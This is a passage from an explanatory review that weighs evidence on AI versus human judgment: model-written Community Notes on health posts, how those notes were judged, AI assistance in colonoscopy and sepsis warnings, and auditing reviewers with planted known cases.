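| All 1,000, if volunteers had to rate every post | 80.0% | 84.0% |

The second row is fairer than the first, but it could still favor volunteers who pick posts on subjects they know well. Randomly assigning posts to people avoids this. The third row is closest to what a platform gets from volunteers, but it counts every missing note as a mistake. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 judged 16.9% of the vaccine posts true, and for many of those the right outcome may be no note.

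### Who judged the health notes

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, analyzed 30,791 Community Notes on health posts on X and found that 87.9% never got enough ratings for a verdict. The median wait was 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for a first verdict.

They then tested whether models could write better notes. The models searched for their own evidence, using the same number of sources and the same cutoff date as the human author. OpenAI's o3 produced acceptable notes 81.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for people.

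Of the three choices that made this lead larger, the selection of human notes mattered most. Volunteers had rated half of the selected notes helpful and half unhelpful, whereas 80% of the health notes with a verdict were helpful. If the set had matched that 80% share, o3's lead would fall from 42 points to 28. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beat people by 8 points on the balanced set with its reasoning mode off, but would trail them by 8 at the 80% share. The comparison on helpful notes alone is more convincing because those human notes had succeeded, and o3 still led by 92.1% to 73.2%.

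Models also judged the notes. GPT-4.1 decided whether the sources were relevant and whether the note represented them correctly, and the final judge, a smaller model, decided whether the note was helpful. Wu and colleagues trained this smaller model on volunteers' verdicts, even though they argue that volunteers often reward fluent writing over accuracy.

The third choice was which text GPT-4.1 saw. It checked each note against one passage per source, which software had selected for its similarity to the post. The models had written their notes from those passages, but a human author could have relied on another part of the page, so some accurate human notes may have failed the check.

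Three people checked GPT-4.1's verdicts and agreed with all 100 on relevance and 99 of 100 on correctness. But they saw its verdict and reasoning first, and the fact-checking and hybrid experiments suggest this can lead people to accept mistakes.

A blind test with human judges is better evidence. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of notes without knowing who had written them, and preferred o3's note in 87. Volunteers had rejected half of the human notes. Even if o3 beat all 50 of those, it also beat at least 37 of the 50 that volunteers had approved. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, won 62 comparisons overall, so it may have beaten as few as 12 of the approved notes. The test supports o3's lead but doesn't show that MedGemma's notes are better than the approved human notes.

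### Where field results and laboratory rankings part

Field and laboratory results agree most clearly that AI helps people spot things in images. Besides MASAI, Sánchez cites a randomized trial of 685 patients in which software that flags growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients with a detected precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. These results also fit the earlier finding that hybrids tend to beat people working alone.

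Crowds did worse in the field than a laboratory ranking would suggest. In the experiment by Allen and colleagues, a crowd probably came close to a professional fact-checker, but its members had to rate the articles they were given. On X, the main weakness is that most notes never get a verdict. Models can also do worse in the field than expected. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system, already in use in hospitals, that had an AUROC of only 0.63 in an outside evaluation.

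Working with AI may also change how well people judge without it. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors who routinely used AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. Something else that changed over the same period could explain the decline. But if AI use caused it, a comparison made after adoption would make the model look better partly because the people had lost practice.

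An organization could rank its own judges by planting known cases in their normal work, which Evans and colleagues suggest as a routine audit. It could put the same known faults into the queues of its human reviewers and its model, rarely enough that the reviewers don't come to expect them. If 1% of items are planted faults and a reviewer handles 1,000 items a month, collecting 100 verdicts on faults takes ten months, and a detection rate near 70% would still have a standard error of almost five percentage points. The planted faults would also have to resemble those that nobody has caught yet.
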